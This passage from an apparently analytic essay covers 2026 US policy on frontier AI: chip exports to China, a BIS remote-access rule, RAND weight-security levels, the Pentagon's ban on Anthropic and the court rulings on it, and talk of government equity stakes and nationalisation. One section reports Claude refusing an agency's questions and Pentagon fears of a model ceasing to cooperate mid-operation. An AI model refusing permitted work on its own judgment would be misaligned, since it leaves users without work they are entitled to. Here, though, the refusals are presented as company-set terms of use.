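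The dispute largely depends on what one thinks AGI would do. Someone who sees AI as a very valuable product can reasonably support letting Nvidia sell last year's chip if the government gets a quarter of the price. Someone who expects the first state with AGI to dominate the others cares mainly about how much computing power reaches Chinese laboratories, and would not see $1 billion in tariffs as much compensation. The administration took a position between the two. It withheld the newest chips, which cost Nvidia a great deal, but allowed sales of older ones that could still train a strong model if a company had enough of them.

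### How many chips reached China?

From February 2026 Washington allowed Nvidia to sell small quantities of H200s to designated Chinese customers. Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026) reports, from Nvidia's accounts, that these sales made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. In the next quarter, to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products to China, but did not say how much of that came from the H200. If it was all H200s, that would be about 96,000 chips, assuming roughly $25,000 each.

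Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) cites Reuters reports that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips. Around 600,000 more were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because 600,000 chips would be worth about $15 billion at the same assumed price. If it is roughly right, the chips in Hong Kong would be enough for six clusters the size of the one xAI built in Memphis in 2024, which used chips of the same generation.

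So Washington was prepared to sell more chips than arrived. Beijing was restricting imports because it wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. This is evidence against the claim that China is racing to AGI, because a government in such a race would probably not leave 600,000 of the best chips it could get in a warehouse. The restrictions could still make sense for a government thinking about its industry in the 2030s.

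On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. Huang, the most vocal advocate of the sales, had lost his job the week before, and the company announced a board committee on national security and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The January rule stayed in force, so Nvidia had stopped voluntarily.

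### The November 2026 rule

BIS released a rule on 15 November that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the size of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's computing between them.

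The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. A Chinese company may still rent large numbers of chips for a system that only ranks or recommends products and content, but not for one that generates text or images. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The threshold is a serious restriction for a customer that wants to train a frontier model, since 760 chips are less than 1 per cent of xAI's first Memphis cluster.

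In an unusual press release, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. According to the new rule, renting by Chinese customers had been illegal since 2023. Companies that relied on the old advice have an obvious ground for a lawsuit.

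The November rule is the best evidence that part of the administration cared where frontier computing power went, because it overrode the preference of the department responsible and hurt American chip sales in friendly countries. Officially, BIS said only that it wanted to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions. It did not say what it feared Chinese laboratories would build.

The same document formally abolished most of the diffusion rule, including the export category for closed model weights, which was the only standing category written for the weights of frontier models. Five months earlier, Commerce had used export law to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5. It did this by sending a directive to an individual company, which it can still do.

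### Who guards the weights?

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) provides the most useful scale for measuring security. It has five levels, each defined by the strongest attack a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person for a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person for a few weeks, $10,000 |
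| 3 | A criminal gang or a disloyal employee | Ten people for some months, $1 million |
| 4 | An ordinary operation by a leading intelligence service | A hundred people for a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | A thousand people for years, $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach the fifth security level, and that getting there would take years and help from the national security agencies. An AI system that could decide the balance of power would need at least that level of protection, because a rival state would willingly spend $1 billion to steal it. Developers were aiming for lower levels. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said that the new measures were not designed to stop the most sophisticated attackers, which include state programmes.

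The government had not required developers to meet any of these levels for the models they train and keep themselves. Biden's 2023 order made companies describe their security, but that requirement ended with the order. The Action Plan's standard for data centres requires them to resist the most capable states, which amounts to level 5, but it is for sites that handle the government's own secrets. The security standards Congress ordered in section 1513 of the 2026 defence act might cover the model weights of companies that sell to the Pentagon, depending on how officials write the standards. Otherwise, agencies offered advice, warnings and joint testing.

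The settlement over Fable 5 added duties for one company, Anthropic. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" and to inform the government of malicious activity, which might include an attempted theft. The quoted text sets no standard for the company's defences.

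Better security would cost developers money and slow their research, since staff could no longer easily reach the weights from their own computers. A general requirement would also probably need a new law. But the Pentagon could have asked for better security in its own contracts at any time. In 2026 it pressed a supplier hard, though for wider rights to use the supplier's model.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

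Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. In 2024 the Pentagon accepted two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which Anthropic called its red lines. In a January 2026 memo, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a right to "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic refused to accept that term.

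In late February the Pentagon threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that these threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The government never invoked the act. It is uncertain whether the act could have forced Anthropic to comply, because it lets officials put their orders for a product first in the queue, and Anthropic did not make a version of Claude trained to ignore its limits.

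Trump and Hegseth announced on social media on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

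Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and again in a final judgment on 27 August. The statute in that case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that a supplier enforcing the terms of its contract in good faith was not an adversary. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. Officials' own conduct counted against them. They had considered using the Defense Production Act, which made sense only if Claude was essential. They had also kept negotiating for a contract after the ban, and by August they were discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

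The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon, and in April it refused to suspend the ban. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges weighing a contained financial loss to one company against courts managing "how, and through whom, the Department of War secures vital AI technology" during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the ban by two votes to one. The second statute, a 2018 procurement law, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the law covers what a supplier does, whatever its motive.

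There was some evidence for this, but not much. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model stopped cooperating in the middle of an operation. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law also required bad intent. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and on 18 November the administration urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The ban remained in force in the meantime, but only for defence work. Other agencies could still use Claude (ETV Bharat,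 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

The Pentagon has a fair case about reliability. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Judge Lin had underrated the uncertainty for commanders when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. But if the Pentagon could not rely on a product, it could buy another. To justify the word "risk" and a ban that also covered contractors, the government needed more than a disagreement about terms.

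In this dispute, the Pentagon seems to have regarded Claude as a good tool that other suppliers could replace. Aschenbrenner expected the state to conclude that no private executive should control such a powerful weapon, and the Pentagon did object to a private company setting limits on how it used the model. But it responded by throwing out one of the two or three strongest American developers, which makes little sense if having the best model decides who wins.

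The ruling may matter more than the dispute, because if the D.C. Circuit's reading stands, the government can exclude a developer from defence work over a restriction trained into its model. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers could now apply to any American company whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. Developers that want Pentagon contracts therefore have a new reason to train their models with the Pentagon's needs in mind, which gives the government some influence over how those companies build AI.

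### Shares in the companies

Owning part of an AI company would give the government a claim on its profits. The model was the government's stake in Intel. In August 2025 it took about 10 per cent of the struggling chipmaker for $8.9 billion, using subsidies that Intel had expected to receive as grants. It had already paid Intel $2.2 billion, which brought its total support to $11.1 billion. The stake let the government gain from a higher share price but came with no board seat through which to influence what Intel made.

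OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised the idea of public shares in AI companies with Trump in 2025, according to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026). In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further on 2 June, announcing a bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. Altman visited him that week and said he could not support 50 per cent but liked the general idea, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are All Talking* (Associated Press, 2026).

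Trump liked the idea too. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him telling reporters on 5 June, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." In July the Financial Times reported early talks in which OpenAI suggested that it and other leading AI companies each give a 5 per cent stake to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money and pays its residents. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) valued OpenAI's stake at $42.6 billion and noted that a deal might need an act of Congress. Anthropic had not discussed giving up shares. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that when TIME asked Trump in the autumn about investing in the two companies, he said, "I might." No deal had followed by early December.

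These talks were about who would profit from AI. A 5 per cent stake without a board seat would not let an official see a training plan, let alone stop one. The administration was also taking or exploring stakes in rare-earth and quantum computing companies and had considered taking over Spirit Airlines, so its interest in owning shares does not depend on any view of AGI. Critics cited in Thubron's publication said the government would be both shareholder and regulator. If so, owning shares might weaken its control, because an official who delayed a dangerous model would lower the value of the public's investment.

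### Nationalisation and command

David Sacks, the former AI czar who by then chaired the president's council of science advisers, answered Sanders on 5 June. He said he could almost support the plan as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public with talk of lost jobs (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). But he objected that "Nationalization of AI will accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward." He also warned that a state in charge of AI could censor and watch its citizens on a scale social media never allowed (LatestLY, 2026, *'AI Won't Just Moderate Posts, It Will Curate Reality'*).

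Sacks called Sanders's plan nationalisation, although Sanders had presented it as a way to pay for health care, education and housing. Sacks had a point, because half of a company's stock could carry enough votes to control it, but the 5 per cent that OpenAI was discussing would not. He also warned about domestic liberty, writing that America would not have won the race if it beat China but ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system. He did not consider whether private companies could keep AGI safe from China's spies, and Aschenbrenner expected the state to step in mainly because he doubted that they could.

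Nobody in the executive branch publicly asked in 2026 for command of development, which would mean officials choosing what to train, where and with whose chips. The closest officials came was control over releases. In the Fable 5 letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would work with the government on protocols and releases for "future models" as well as current ones, and OpenAI let officials approve the first customers for GPT-5.6. Altman, quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

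Some industry leaders discussed greater government control. In March, Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, said that if AI companies took people's jobs and refused to help the military, the country would nationalise their technology. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* also quotes Altman, who had long thought it might be "better if building AGI were a government project" but said this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory.
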